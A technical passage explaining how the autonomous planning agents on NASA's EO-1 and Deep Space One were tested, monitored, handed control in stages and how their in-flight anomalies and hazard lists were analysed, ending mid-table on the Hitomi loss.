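This is about seven times the number of runs available. But a single test sets all 38 parameters, so it can cover one combination for each of the 703 pairs. A smaller example shows how this saves tests. Three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but these four tests cover every pair of values:

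| Test | Cover | Recorder | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | Standby | Sun |
| 2 | Closed | Recording | Eclipse |
| 3 | Open | Standby | Eclipse |
| 4 | Open | Recording | Sun |

For EO-1, any test set needed at least 25 tests, because each pair has 25 combinations. The team planned to get the number below 100 with an existing method that the Remote Agent team had also used.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine. None of the four tests in the example, for instance, has an open cover, a running recorder and an eclipse together. It is also unclear whether the EO-1 team ever ran its pairwise set. NASA JPL still describes it as a plan, and Cichy and colleagues leave it out of their list of test sets.

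### The tests the team describes

Cichy and colleagues describe three sets of tests.

The **baseline set** followed the normal routine of about five observations, a downlink and the clearing of the recorder. The team had already used this scenario to review the models, so they could easily trace any failure.

For the **stochastic set**, the team drew values at random from a bell curve around each normal value, with the width set so that about 95% of values would be acceptable. For example, an eclipse normally lasts 30 minutes, and anything from 25 to 35 is acceptable, so the standard deviation would be 2.5 minutes. If the draws are independent, two given parameters will both be extreme in about one test in 400. The team also generated sets that favoured unusual and extreme values.

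The **environmental set** changed conditions while the agent was working. The simulator could return a result slightly different from what the agent expected, or change any parameter at a chosen moment. For example, engineers could open a cover just after a turn began.

The environmental set was best suited to testing the hazard table, because many of the table's safeguards act only after something has gone wrong. In 2003, Chien and colleagues wrote that tests of the fault scenarios from the safety analysis were still being developed. NASA JPL repeats this in a report covering events up to August 2005, but may have reused the older text.

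The parameters also did not fully cover the overheating hazard. None of the 22 state parameters is a temperature, so these tests did not vary how warm Hyperion was at the start. The longest image in the list by Cichy and colleagues lasts 60 seconds, far short of the 19-minute limit.

### Deciding whether a run passed

A run failed if the agent broke any spacecraft, operations or safety constraint. The team had thousands of simulated commands to check, so it needed software to detect violations and used two separate programs.

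The first was the simulator, which followed the activities that CASPER scheduled and SCL carried out, and checked their timing, states and resource use against the constraints in CASPER's model.

The second was the **safety monitor**. Its developers had no knowledge of either of the agent's models. The monitor read only the agent's commands and passed them to state machines, small programs that track a condition as it changes. For Hyperion, a state machine could start a timer at the turn-on command and report a violation if no turn-off command followed within 19 minutes. The team treated every violation the monitor found as a high-priority defect.

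Some examples show how the two programs complement each other:

| Error | Simulator | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER breaks its own model and leaves Hyperion on for 25 minutes | Detects it | Detects it |
| SCL turns a correct activity into the wrong commands | May miss it, because it checks activities | Detects it if the commands break a constraint |
| Someone enters ALI's 60-minute limit for Hyperion in CASPER's model | Misses it | Detects it if a test runs past 19 minutes |
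| A cover sticks open after a correct command to close it | Can detect a later turn as unsafe if the test includes the fault | Misses it, because the commands look correct |
| The documents give a 19-minute limit, but damage begins after 17 | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row shows the monitor's main weakness. Its code was independent of the agent's models, but its constraints came from the same reviews as the models' constraints. It could therefore detect an error in copying a constraint into a model, but not a constraint that the reviewers had got wrong or missed.

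An agent that did nothing would pass both checks in most tests, so the team wrote another program to check whether CASPER had achieved the week's goals. This third check matters for safety as well as science, because a test in which the agent never opens a cover provides no evidence that it would close one.

### How closely the testbeds matched the satellite

The team ran most of its tests on 12 ordinary workstations, which could simulate a week in about two hours. They had a different operating system and much faster processors than EO-1, so they were useful for finding errors in the models but not in timing. Ten computer boards ran the satellite's operating system, and three flight testbeds ran the flight software on the satellite's type of processor, at 12 MHz. The boards and flight testbeds ran only in real time, so a simulated week took a week.

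The flight testbeds used a separate simulator called VirtualSat, whose developers worked independently of the agent's team. It modelled each subsystem of the satellite, including some that CASPER and SCL did not. This made it a better test of the third property than a simulator based on CASPER's own constraints.

Even these testbeds had no real instruments, data recorder or radio transceiver, and because of gaps like these, testing missed several errors that reached orbit. The team also had to guess how long the image analysis would take on board, because it had timed the analysis only on workstations. NASA JPL describes those workstations as several orders of magnitude faster than the flight testbeds.

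A testbed can also produce a false alarm. During ground tests of a downlink, the main computer reset when the agent sent its commands, which had never happened in orbit. The commands matched the normal sequence, and engineers could cause the same reset with ground commands alone. They concluded that the testbed was at fault and went ahead with the flight test, which succeeded.

### What the release rule could prove

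The team cleared a version of the software for flight only after it had run for a minimum time on each type of testbed without an identified failure. The minimum was one simulated year on the workstations, one month on the boards and one week on the flight testbeds.

A short calculation shows how much each clean run proves. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is

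Pr(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 / T after a test of length T with no failures.

| Testbed | Clean run required | 95% upper bound on failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations | 1 year | 3 |
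| Boards with the flight operating system | 1 month | 36 |
| Flight testbeds | 1 week | 156 |

A version that failed three times a week on average would have about a 5% chance of passing the flight testbed requirement, though the true failure rates may have been much lower. The simulated year on workstations adds no evidence about timing faults that appear only on the flight testbeds.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

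- **The tests resemble real operations.** Deliberately extreme tests could make the agent look worse than it would be in orbit, while an unrealistic simulator could make it look better.
- **Someone notices every failure.** The rule counted only identified failures, so an error that both checking programs missed would not have stopped a release.
- **The failure rate is constant.** A flawed model fails only in particular situations, and if the tests leave those out, running them for longer will not help.
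- **The bound applies to one version, tested once.** If the team tested ten versions in turn, each failing three times a year on average, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the one-year requirement.

The bounds cover failures of every kind, most of which would not endanger the satellite. Cichy and colleagues also describe the rule as a way to ensure stability, not as a proof of safety. The team would have needed three years of failure-free running on one flight testbed, or one year on all three, to lower the bound for the testbeds to one failure a year.

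In total, the team did more testing than the rule required. The workstations and other automated testbeds simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months. That equals a little over 300 week-long cases, far fewer than the 2,400 the team had expected to have room for. The six years also included different versions of the software, so they do not count as one long test of the same software.

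### Handing over control in stages

The real satellite was the only complete test of whether the models were right. The team therefore increased the agent's authority gradually, while people kept other ways to check its work. The table combines NASA JPL's flight log with the account by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*:

| Date | What the agent's software did | What limited the risk |
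|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Looked for clouds in an image on board | The satellite did not act on the result |
| May 2003 | Sent simple commands through the software bridge, then through SCL | Operators watched during ground contacts |
| July–August 2003 | Generated commands on the ground for EO-1 to carry out | Engineers had the commands before they went up, and the original flight software ran them |
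| October 2003 | Planned and carried out a calibration on board | The goals were simple, and operators watched during a series of contacts |
| January 2004 | Planned images, took them and sent them down | Operators at first watched the critical part of the observation |
| March–May 2004 | Analysed images and chose new targets | The software only simulated the deletion of unwanted images |
| November 2004 onwards | Served as the mission's primary operations system, around the clock from January 2005 | Operators could still close the software bridge during a contact |

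A full observation took several hours and a contact lasted only about ten minutes, so operators could not watch all of it. They first scheduled a contact for when the instruments would collect data. Once that worked, they let the agent run the entire sequence "in the blind", with nobody watching.

The simulated deletion let the team check the agent's decisions without losing data. When the agent judged an image too cloudy to keep, it ran a dummy activity instead of erasing the image. The satellite then sent the image down, and people could see whether the decision was right.

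The original plan included another stage in June 2003, in which CASPER and SCL would run on the satellite and produce commands that the bridge would block, so that engineers could inspect them first. Such a test does not appear in the log or in Rabideau and colleagues' account. The team had also planned to give the agent full control in July 2003, but the agent did not take its first science image until six months later.

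NASA JPL declared the agent fully validated in May 2004, after it had completed each of four tasks five times: taking an image, sending it to Earth, deciding whether to keep it and choosing a new target. This showed that the agent could do the tasks, but it is weak evidence of reliability. The log also includes unsuccessful attempts, which did not count towards the five. Even without those failures, five successes in five attempts would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

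The team also tested the scenario for each flight experiment, choosing it about a week ahead and running it several times on a flight testbed. Engineers checked that CASPER produced a plan without conflicts, that the planned goals fitted the modelled constraints, and that SCL's commands were on time and in a safe order. After the flight, they compared the satellite's logs with the testbed results and corrected the software where the two differed.

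Rabideau and colleagues describe ground software that routinely tested the chosen observations on a testbed before operators sent the goals to the satellite. This restored only part of the check that operators have with a conventional sequence, because the agent could still change its plan in orbit after a failed command or an unexpected image.

### Helping operators predict and explain the agent's behaviour

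Once an agent has control, operators need to know what it is likely to do and, afterwards, why it acted as it did. On EO-1, CASPER's telemetry reported any difference between the satellite's actual state and the state its plan predicted. Such a difference could reveal an error in the model before the error caused a failure.

Operators of a conventional spacecraft usually have one prediction to compare with the telemetry, but an autonomous agent may have thousands of acceptable courses of action. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes tools designed for this problem, using an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton.

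Their prediction tool works in four steps:

1. Scientists and engineers enter the spacecraft's goals and priorities.
2. They describe what could vary, such as how long an activity takes or how likely a camera is to fail, and give each a probability.
3. The software draws a set of conditions at random and simulates the mission with a copy of the onboard planner. It repeats this many times.
4. It groups similar results and shows how likely each group is. If some results come too close to a limit, the team changes the goals and runs the simulations again.

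Suppose the team runs 10,000 simulations and none exceeds a temperature limit. By the rule of three, the chance of exceeding it is probably below 3 in 10,000, but only if the simulator and the probabilities are right. The simulations will not include a stuck cover unless someone has entered that possibility.

After the spacecraft sends its data, a second tool finds the group of predictions that best matches what happened. It can then show operators only the unexpected events, including predicted events that did not occur.

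Another program estimates information that the spacecraft did not send. Castano and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for gas plumes on Triton and reports none. There may be no plumes, or the detection threshold may be too high. The program compares such explanations by how well they fit all the available data.

With invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the threshold is wrong, in which case the agent never detects a plume. With the right threshold, it detects one on 60% of passes, independently each time. After five passes without a detection, the probability that the threshold is wrong rises to

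0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 84%

Operators would then have good reason to check the threshold, even though the agent had not reported a fault.

Castano and colleagues tested mock-ups of the tools with six people at JPL over three days. The participants planned observations of plumes on Triton, then examined the results of a simulated flyby in which a camera had reset itself. They generally completed their tasks, and they used the groups of predictions to find plans that came close to a limit on time or power. Some scientists wanted the detailed simulations earlier. They had argued over which observations to drop before learning that there was a 2% chance of getting all of them.

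The study is a useful test of the design but not of safety. Two of the six participants belonged to the research team, and a facilitator had to operate the mock-ups. The researchers did not compare the tools with existing ones or measure whether operators could spot a dangerous plan. A stronger test would be to hide known errors in some plans and count how many the operators found with and without the tools.

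## What went wrong in flight?

NASA JPL counted about 25 anomalies on EO-1 over the 22 months to July 2005. Four of them resulted in lost images, and NASA JPL mentions no damage to the satellite. Anomalies were generally more frequent just after the team installed a new version of the agent's software.

The team sorted the anomalies by cause. A model error is a wrong description of the satellite in CASPER or SCL, a software error is an ordinary programming mistake, and an operator error is a mistake by people on the ground. The team also had a category for hardware faults, but considered these rare and did not concentrate on detecting them.

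NASA JPL describes 14 of the anomalies one by one. Tran and colleagues analyse three of those in more depth and add another, from 26 February 2005. The table lists the remaining 11:

| Date | Type | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Sept 2003 | Software | A test command lacked a field that ALI required | ALI rejected the command |
| 19 Nov 2003 | Software | The agent's tasks kept a critical task from running | The recorder's computer reset during an observation |
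| 7 Apr 2004 | Software | The agent's extra commands overfilled a routing table | The computer reset, and the agent was down for several days |
| 11 Aug 2004 | Model | The plan stopped the recorder too early | The recorder received its stop command before the instruments had stopped |
| 15 Nov 2004 | Operator | Two upload procedures used different memory addresses | CASPER received random values and went back to its existing plan |
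| 1 Dec 2004 | Operator | A supporting activity reached CASPER too close to its start time | EO-1 lost one scene |
| 6 Dec 2004 | Operator | Two scenes had the same file number | EO-1 could not record the second |
| 7 Feb 2005 | Software | An image summary overwrote CASPER's data | The software crashed |
| 21 Feb 2005 | Model | CASPER mishandled two overlapping scenes | EO-1 lost 11 scenes |
| 2 May 2005 | Software | A ground procedure deleted a file that CASPER was reading | CASPER stopped, and the agent missed two contacts |
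| 19 June 2005 | Model | CASPER again mishandled two overlapping scenes | Covers stayed open until SCL closed them |

NASA JPL calls model errors the most common type of anomaly, but it labels five of its 14 examples as model errors, six as software errors and three as operator errors. The anomalies it does not describe may explain the difference. The labels are also loose, because the team classed the failures of 21 February and 19 June as model errors but fixed both by patching CASPER's scheduling algorithm.

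Those two failures both began with overlapping scenes. In February, CASPER tried to separate two of them and left the satellite in a state it could not correct by itself. Later scenes conflicted with that state, so CASPER kept deleting them, and operators noticed only when the expected images did not arrive. The team patched the algorithm. Four months later, another overlap led CASPER to send SCL the activity that opened the covers but not the one that closed them.

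CASPER again began deleting later scenes but kept a command to turn the satellite back towards Earth. SCL had to close the covers before allowing the turn. Of the published anomalies, this came closest to the sun-exposure risk in the hazard table. NASA JPL does not report how long the covers had been open.

### 1 April 2004: a finished step judged to have failed

The agent was to photograph sea ice at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, copy the image from the recorder into memory and analyse it twice. The first analysis, to identify snow, water, ice and land, would start as soon as the copying ended. The second, to search for clouds, would start an hour later. In both models, neither analysis could begin until the copying had succeeded.

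The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code caused SCL's check on it to time out. SCL treated the step as failed and left its database record unchanged. CASPER, which was monitoring that record, detected a conflict with the planned analyses. It had already committed the surface analysis to SCL and could not withdraw it, so SCL blocked that analysis at its final check. CASPER still had time to remove the cloud search from the plan.

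Operators saw SCL's warnings at the next contact and worked out the cause from log files and replayed telemetry. Tran and colleagues present the case as evidence for the layered design, since SCL stopped an activity that CASPER was too slow to cancel. The case is good evidence that the mechanism worked, but both layers relied on the same false record. Tran and colleagues suggest that the model should use several database records to confirm completion.

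### 15 July 2004: a check that could not pass

The agent was due to send its stored images to the ground over the X-band radio and then clear the recorder. SCL's model required the radio's voltage and current to be at the correct levels before the radio could be switched on. But those readings were valid only once the radio was on, so SCL did not start the downlink.

SCL then would not clear the recorder, because the model required a successful downlink first. This protected the images. Operators noticed that no data was arriving, started the downlink by hand and received everything.

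Ground tests had missed the error because the testbed had no real radio, and its simulator always returned readings for a radio that was switched on. The team repaired the model by deleting the constraint on voltage and current. NASA JPL dates this anomaly to 14 July, a day earlier than Tran and colleagues do.

### 31 January 2005: an operator's action and a deleted contact

Operators made an unscheduled contact with EO-1 and manually switched on its radio transceiver. SCL's database correctly recorded the transceiver as on. CASPER then carried that value forward to the next scheduled contact, several hours later, which began with a command to switch the transceiver on.

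CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to go from off to on or from on to off, but not from on to on. CASPER therefore found a conflict and deleted the scheduled contact. The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, which removed the conflict, but CASPER did not restore the contact because of the risk of adding it too close to its start time.

The team deleted the rule about changes of state so that operators could make unscheduled contacts without disturbing the plan. Tran and colleagues also discuss having CASPER delay resolving a conflict until it has to, which would have given this conflict time to disappear. That feature was still experimental, and the team did not install it on EO-1.

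### 26 February 2005: a closed cover read as open

After the spacecraft imaged an area in Peru, SCL commanded ALI's cover to close. The cover closed, but the computer was unusually busy and SCL did not process the new reading in time. SCL treated the command as failed and sent it again. The repeated command did no harm because the cover was already closed, and the only sign of trouble was one warning at the next contact.

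When Tran and colleagues wrote their account, the team was still looking for the cause of the extra load. They propose that SCL compare the two measurements of a cover's position that Hyperion provides. This would help if one sensor gave a wrong reading, but it might not have helped here, because SCL was late in processing its data and a second reading through the same database could have been just as late.

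### Timing errors that appeared only in flight

Several other problems arose because events in orbit took longer than the models assumed. The instruments received their start commands after a delay of several seconds, which was a large error for an eight-second image. The flight testbeds had only simulated the receipt of those commands. Several more flights showed the same delay, so the team changed SCL's model to issue the commands several seconds earlier.

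A fixed correction like this works only while the delay stays the same. The February cover warning shows that the computer's load, and therefore SCL's reaction time, could change without notice.

In August 2004, the model placed the command to stop the recorder very close to the command to stop the instruments. SCL had a rule against stopping the recorder while the instruments were collecting data, but the instruments' status arrived too slowly for the rule to work properly. The team restored the correct order by moving the recorder's command later in CASPER's plan. The status data still arrived slowly, so a similar rule on another pair of commands could fail in the same way.

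The reset of November 2003 was also a timing failure. The memory scrub task had to run at least every eight seconds, or the computer would reset. During a demanding observation, a higher-priority task belonging to the agent probably delayed memory scrub too long. Engineers could not reproduce the failure on a testbed, but found this explanation by reading the code.

### When a safeguard blocks the wrong thing

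None of the four cases that Tran and colleagues analysed endangered EO-1. In three, the safeguards stopped activities the operators wanted: two image analyses, a downlink and a ground contact. In the fourth, SCL repeated a harmless command. This fits a design in which the agent usually withholds a command when in doubt.

In February 2005, SCL's old data showed a closed cover as open, so SCL sent an unnecessary command. If the data had instead shown an open cover as closed, SCL could have allowed a dangerous turn, just as it let the recorder's stop command through in August 2004.

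Blocking a contact also reduces safety, because operators can intervene only during a contact. In July 2004 and May 2005, operators started missed contacts by hand, so they could still reach the spacecraft after the agent had blocked a contact.

### What to do after deleting a constraint

The July and January repairs each removed a constraint. Tran and colleagues call the January repair "not ideal" but report that the team found no risk to the spacecraft. They do not describe how either repair affected the hazard analysis.

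Before deleting a constraint, engineers should find its row in the hazard table and establish what it was meant to prevent. The July check may have been there to detect a faulty power supply. If so, the check was reasonable but came at the wrong point in the sequence. SCL could have switched the radio on, waited for the readings to settle, checked them and only then started the downlink.

The January rule may also have been useful, because without it CASPER would no longer detect a conflict if someone accidentally left the transceiver on before a contact. A narrower repair would let a contact start with the transceiver on or off, and separately limit how long it could stay on. To decide whether that limit was worthwhile, engineers would need to know the transceiver's power use and thermal limits.

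Both deleted constraints concerned a transceiver, possibly the same one. If so, that transceiver lost one check in SCL and another in CASPER within seven months. Each change could look harmless when reviewed alone, but a hazard table listing the layers side by side would show the combined loss.

The team would then need to repeat the tests for that row without the deleted constraint, to show that the remaining safeguards work. It should also look for any SCL check it had generated from a deleted CASPER constraint, because SCL might otherwise continue to block an activity that CASPER now permits. Someone responsible for the hazard should formally accept any remaining risk, as the European standard requires.

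The same applies to changes outside the agent's models. After the November 2003 reset, EO-1's flight software engineers agreed that memory scrub, which normally finds and corrects bits changed by radiation, did not need to be a critical task. A delay in it would therefore no longer trigger a reset. The decision may have been sound, but it relaxed a protection in the flight software, which the team relied on to be independent of the agent.

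### What formal verification found in Remote Agent

Deep Space One is a useful comparison because researchers had formally verified part of its agent before flight. The agent, called Remote Agent, consisted of a planner, an executive and a program that diagnosed faults. In April and May 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN to examine core functions of the executive (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*).

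A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a program can reach. For a program with several tasks running at once, this includes every order in which the tasks can take turns. An ordinary test covers only the order that occurs when it runs.

The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a model of 500 lines. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took roughly another week. They tested two properties:

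- A task must release all its locks before it ends. A lock reserves a condition, such as "camera on", so that another task cannot change it.
- If a locked condition unexpectedly stops being true, every task that depends on it must end or receive an interrupt.

Using SPIN, the researchers found five errors. One broke the rule on releasing locks, three broke the rule on lost conditions, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The agent's programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors. But the researchers had simplified the code by hand, without proving that the model preserved every error, so they could have missed others.

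One of the five errors was in a task that watched for lost conditions. The task checked whether anything had changed and, if not, went to sleep until the next signal. If a change occurred between the check and the sleep, the task missed the signal and slept anyway. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section, so that other tasks could not interrupt between them.

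### The deadlock on Deep Space One

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team noticed at about 7 a.m. the next day that the agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped issuing commands from the plan, although other parts of the agent were still running. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team collected diagnostic data and, SpaceDaily reports, stopped the experiment at 4:10 p.m.

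Two of the executive's tasks were in a deadlock, in which each waits for the other. A simplified sequence shows how it could happen:

| Step | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for a signal from B and finds none | Is still working |
| 2 | Has not yet started to wait | Signals A, then waits for A's reply |
| 3 | Starts to wait for a signal from B | Is still waiting for A |

Task A had missed the signal, so neither task could continue. The error followed the same pattern as the one in the 1997 model and had the same remedy. Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check had ended, so the check could not have caught it. The researchers were evaluating the technique and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

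After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without help from the flight team. On Friday afternoon, some of them began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of that code and by Sunday morning had found the deadlock with Java PathFinder, a tool that translates Java programs for SPIN. They had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they recognised the pattern from 1997. This shows that model checking could confirm a suspicion quickly, but not that it would have found the error as quickly in the full program.

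The deadlock had never occurred in ground testing. McHale quotes Nicola Muscettola, of the agent's team, as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times. If those runs were independent and comparable to the flight, the rule of three would put the chance of a deadlock below about 0.1% per run, and it would be surprising for one to occur on the first flight. Nayak and colleagues instead refer to thousands of "races", meaning occasions when the outcome depended on which task acted first. A single flight could contain many races, and if each had a 0.1% chance of deadlock, 50 of them would give about a 5% chance during the flight. Conditions in orbit may also have made a deadlock more likely, since small differences in timing can change the order of tasks.

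The team prepared a repair within a day, but the Deep Space One project declined to install it because it had not been tested enough. The agent flew again on Friday for six hours with the known error still in place. The estimated chance of recurrence was low, and there was a contingency plan. The team had been similarly cautious before flight, when its change board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. Each repair could introduce a new error, and there was less and less time to repeat the tests.

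The deadlock did not recur on Friday, but Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that a measurement was lost before it reached the agent, which then had a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state. They had not found the cause. The error was harmless, and the agent completed its remaining objectives. Resending the measurement at regular intervals could have corrected the estimate, but the team had left that feature out of the experiment.

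A deadlock differs from a safeguard that blocks a wanted action. On Deep Space One, it left the agent unable to command a running engine to stop. The spacecraft could tolerate this for hours, but EO-1's Hyperion instrument had a 19-minute limit. If SCL had stalled during an observation, the stall might have disabled both the planned turn-off and SCL's own elapsed-time rule, leaving the flight software to shut Hyperion down.

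Model checking can find such a deadlock, but it might not have found EO-1's faulty voltage check, because that would have required a correct model of how the real radio behaved. Bernard and colleagues report that wrong models were also common during Remote Agent's development. About 45% of the 233 problem reports on its planner concerned the model. The planner's tests were also based on the assumption that the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour.

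### What the flight record leaves out

The evidence comes from very few missions. *The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012) described Remote Agent as still the only case of an interplanetary spacecraft under fully autonomous control. Three Corner Sat, a small mission that carried CASPER and SCL, could have provided more evidence, but a deployment failure ended it after its launch in December 2004.

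The people who built the agents wrote most of the accounts. They had the best access to the data, but they also chose which events to publish. Tran and colleagues include the harmless cover warning of 26 February 2005, for example, but not the loss of 11 scenes five days earlier. JPL describes the diagnosis of Remote Agent's deadlock as an important benefit of the test. That is fair for an experiment, but on an operational mission the diagnosis would do little to make up for the deadlock.

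Neither team published a count of near misses. A satellite could remain undamaged because its agent never issued a dangerous command, or because the agent issued many and the lower layers blocked them. To tell which happened, engineers would need to record every command a safeguard blocked, whether it was actually dangerous, and which other safeguards could still have stopped it.

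## Can a list of hazards be shown to be complete?

Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, even if it is. Engineers can check the list against documents, past failures and specialists' judgement, but none of these covers everything that could go wrong.

### Why no proof is available

Software can cause harm while working as specified. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five accidents from 1996 to 1999 and found that in most of them the components met their specifications but caused harm in combination. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the guidance software produced a number too large for it to store. The main and backup computers both shut down, as they were designed to do after a hardware fault, and the rocket broke up. Checking the software against its specification would find nothing wrong here. Reviewers have to judge whether the specification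 itself is safe, and they have no higher specification to compare it with.

Leveson also cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

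Interactions also make it hard to show that a list of hazards is complete, because there are too many combinations of conditions for anyone to examine. Each extra safeguard adds more combinations. In a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight came from the code that managed the two versions, and none came from the control software itself.

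Engineers can also be wrong about the hardware, as the EO-1 team was about when the spacecraft's radio readings were valid. They are unlikely to list a hazard that they think the hardware makes impossible.

Finally, there is no rule for when to stop looking for hazards. A team usually stops when it runs out of time or its reviews find nothing new, but finding nothing new may only mean that the method has found all it can. Past experience is also a poor guide. Before a 1999 Titan rocket launch, the team rated the preparation of software constants as low risk because it had never caused a problem, but a wrong constant then left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

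Engineers could make a list complete by making its entries very broad. Leveson criticises a hazard analysis whose only software entry was "Flight software fails to execute properly". That entry covers a great deal but gives a programmer no specific failure to prevent. "Software shuts down the descent engines too early" would be much more useful, but no one can show that a list of entries that specific is complete.

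### The reply from probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a set of triplets:

risk = {(scenario, likelihood, consequence)}

They accept that any real list of scenarios is finite, so they add a category for everything not on the list and estimate its likelihood from the available evidence, including operating experience.

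EO-1's agent had collected more than 3,000 images by August 2005 with no reported damage to the satellite. If each image were an independent trial under similar conditions, the rule of three would put the chance of damage below about 1 in 1,000 per image, whether or not anyone had listed the cause. But a rate just under that limit would still give about a 95% chance of damage over the next 3,000 images. This estimate also requires a flight record, which a spacecraft doesn't have before launch.

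Defenders of quantitative risk assessment do not need to claim that it finds every hazard, because even an incomplete assessment can show engineers which known risks deserve the most effort. Apostolakis (2003) argues in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* that the method complements traditional safety methods and that peer review is an essential part of it.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid, in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, reply that there is too little evidence that quantitative assessment in general is fit for purpose. Blaming bad results on bad assessments, as its defenders often do, helps only if someone can tell a bad assessment from a good one beforehand. The paper offers a checklist of known flaws for doing this. Reviewers can use it to improve an assessment, but not to determine how much risk lies in the "everything else" category.

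Official investigations of three spacecraft losses show how hazards are missed in practice. All three spacecraft used conventional automation, with fixed sequences and control rules, rather than a planning agent like EO-1's. The losses are still relevant because an agent relies on the same kinds of sensors, estimates and fault protection.

### Mars Polar Lander: a known hazard that never reached the software

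NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. It sent no telemetry on the way down, so the cause remains unconfirmed. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* concludes that the software probably shut down the engines too early, if the lander was still working by then. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, including loss of control and a landing site too rough for the design.

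The lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The probable sequence was:

1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded. The jolt made at least one sensor signal a touchdown for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it recorded a touchdown.
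3. The false signal ended, but the software did not erase the record.
4. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors stuck in the "touchdown" position. The sensor now read correctly, so it passed.
5. The software then began to act on touchdown records. It found the old one and shut down the engines.
6. The lander fell and hit the ground at roughly 20 metres a second.

A test on 16 June 1997, two weeks before the review of the touchdown code, had revealed the false signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend that review, and the programmers did not know about the signals.

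The system requirements also included one that would have dealt with them. The software was not to use touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. But the reason was not given, and whoever copied the system requirements into the software requirements left this one out, so the testers had no such requirement to test.

A further test in June 1998 might have exposed the error, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly. Technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the leg deployment. Engineers found the error on the next lander, when a tester pressed the touchdown button too soon, let go and saw the engines shut down anyway. Adding one line of code, which resets the touchdown record on each cycle, fixed it.

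So the project listed the hazard but did not account for it in the software. A longer list would not have helped. The project needed to link the hazard to the requirement, the code and a test, which is the purpose of a hazard table.

The investigation also gives some support to the case for formal analysis. After the loss, a fault tree led engineers to another error that reviews and tests had missed, in the code for switching to a backup receiver after landing. JPL recommends that projects consider making a fault tree before they plan their tests.

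### Schiaparelli: a hazard nobody had listed

The European Space Agency built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. It crashed on 19 October 2016. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it transmitted data during its descent, so the inquiry could reconstruct the events in detail. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives this sequence:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure.
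2. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the craft was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate.
3. The craft was really swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of its orientation ended up wrong by about 165°, so that the craft seemed to be almost upside down.
4. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software combined it with the wrong orientation and calculated a negative altitude.
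5. The software released the parachute and fired the thrusters for only three seconds, because it had calculated that the craft was already below the surface.
6. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at around 150 metres a second.

The fourth step comes from a simple formula:

altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt)

With a tilt of 165°, the cosine is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km.

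The sensor's flag stayed up for far longer than the 15 milliseconds the team expected. At 150° a second, a rate that simulations before the flight had shown to be possible, a craft turns about 2° in 15 milliseconds and needs more than a second to turn 165°. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered, or later tested how the sensor behaved at its limit.

This hazard was not listed. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the team did not consider saturation, a rotation beyond the sensor's range, "as a feared event". The parachute model left out some forces that occur at supersonic speed, so violent swinging looked unlikely in the simulations. When NASA ran a more detailed model after the crash, the simulated rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in many cases.

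The software detected that the radar and the orientation estimate disagreed, but its designers had planned only for a faulty radar. When the disagreement lasted more than five seconds, the software used the radar because landing without it was impossible. It did not check whether the orientation estimate was wrong.

The inquiry adds that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and engineers would probably never have discovered the other weaknesses. A successful flight is therefore weak evidence that a hazard list is complete.

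### Hitomi: a fault made worse by the protective response

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray satellite that broke up on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the events from telemetry and simulations, and some of the times are estimates:

| Japanese time | Event |
|---|---|
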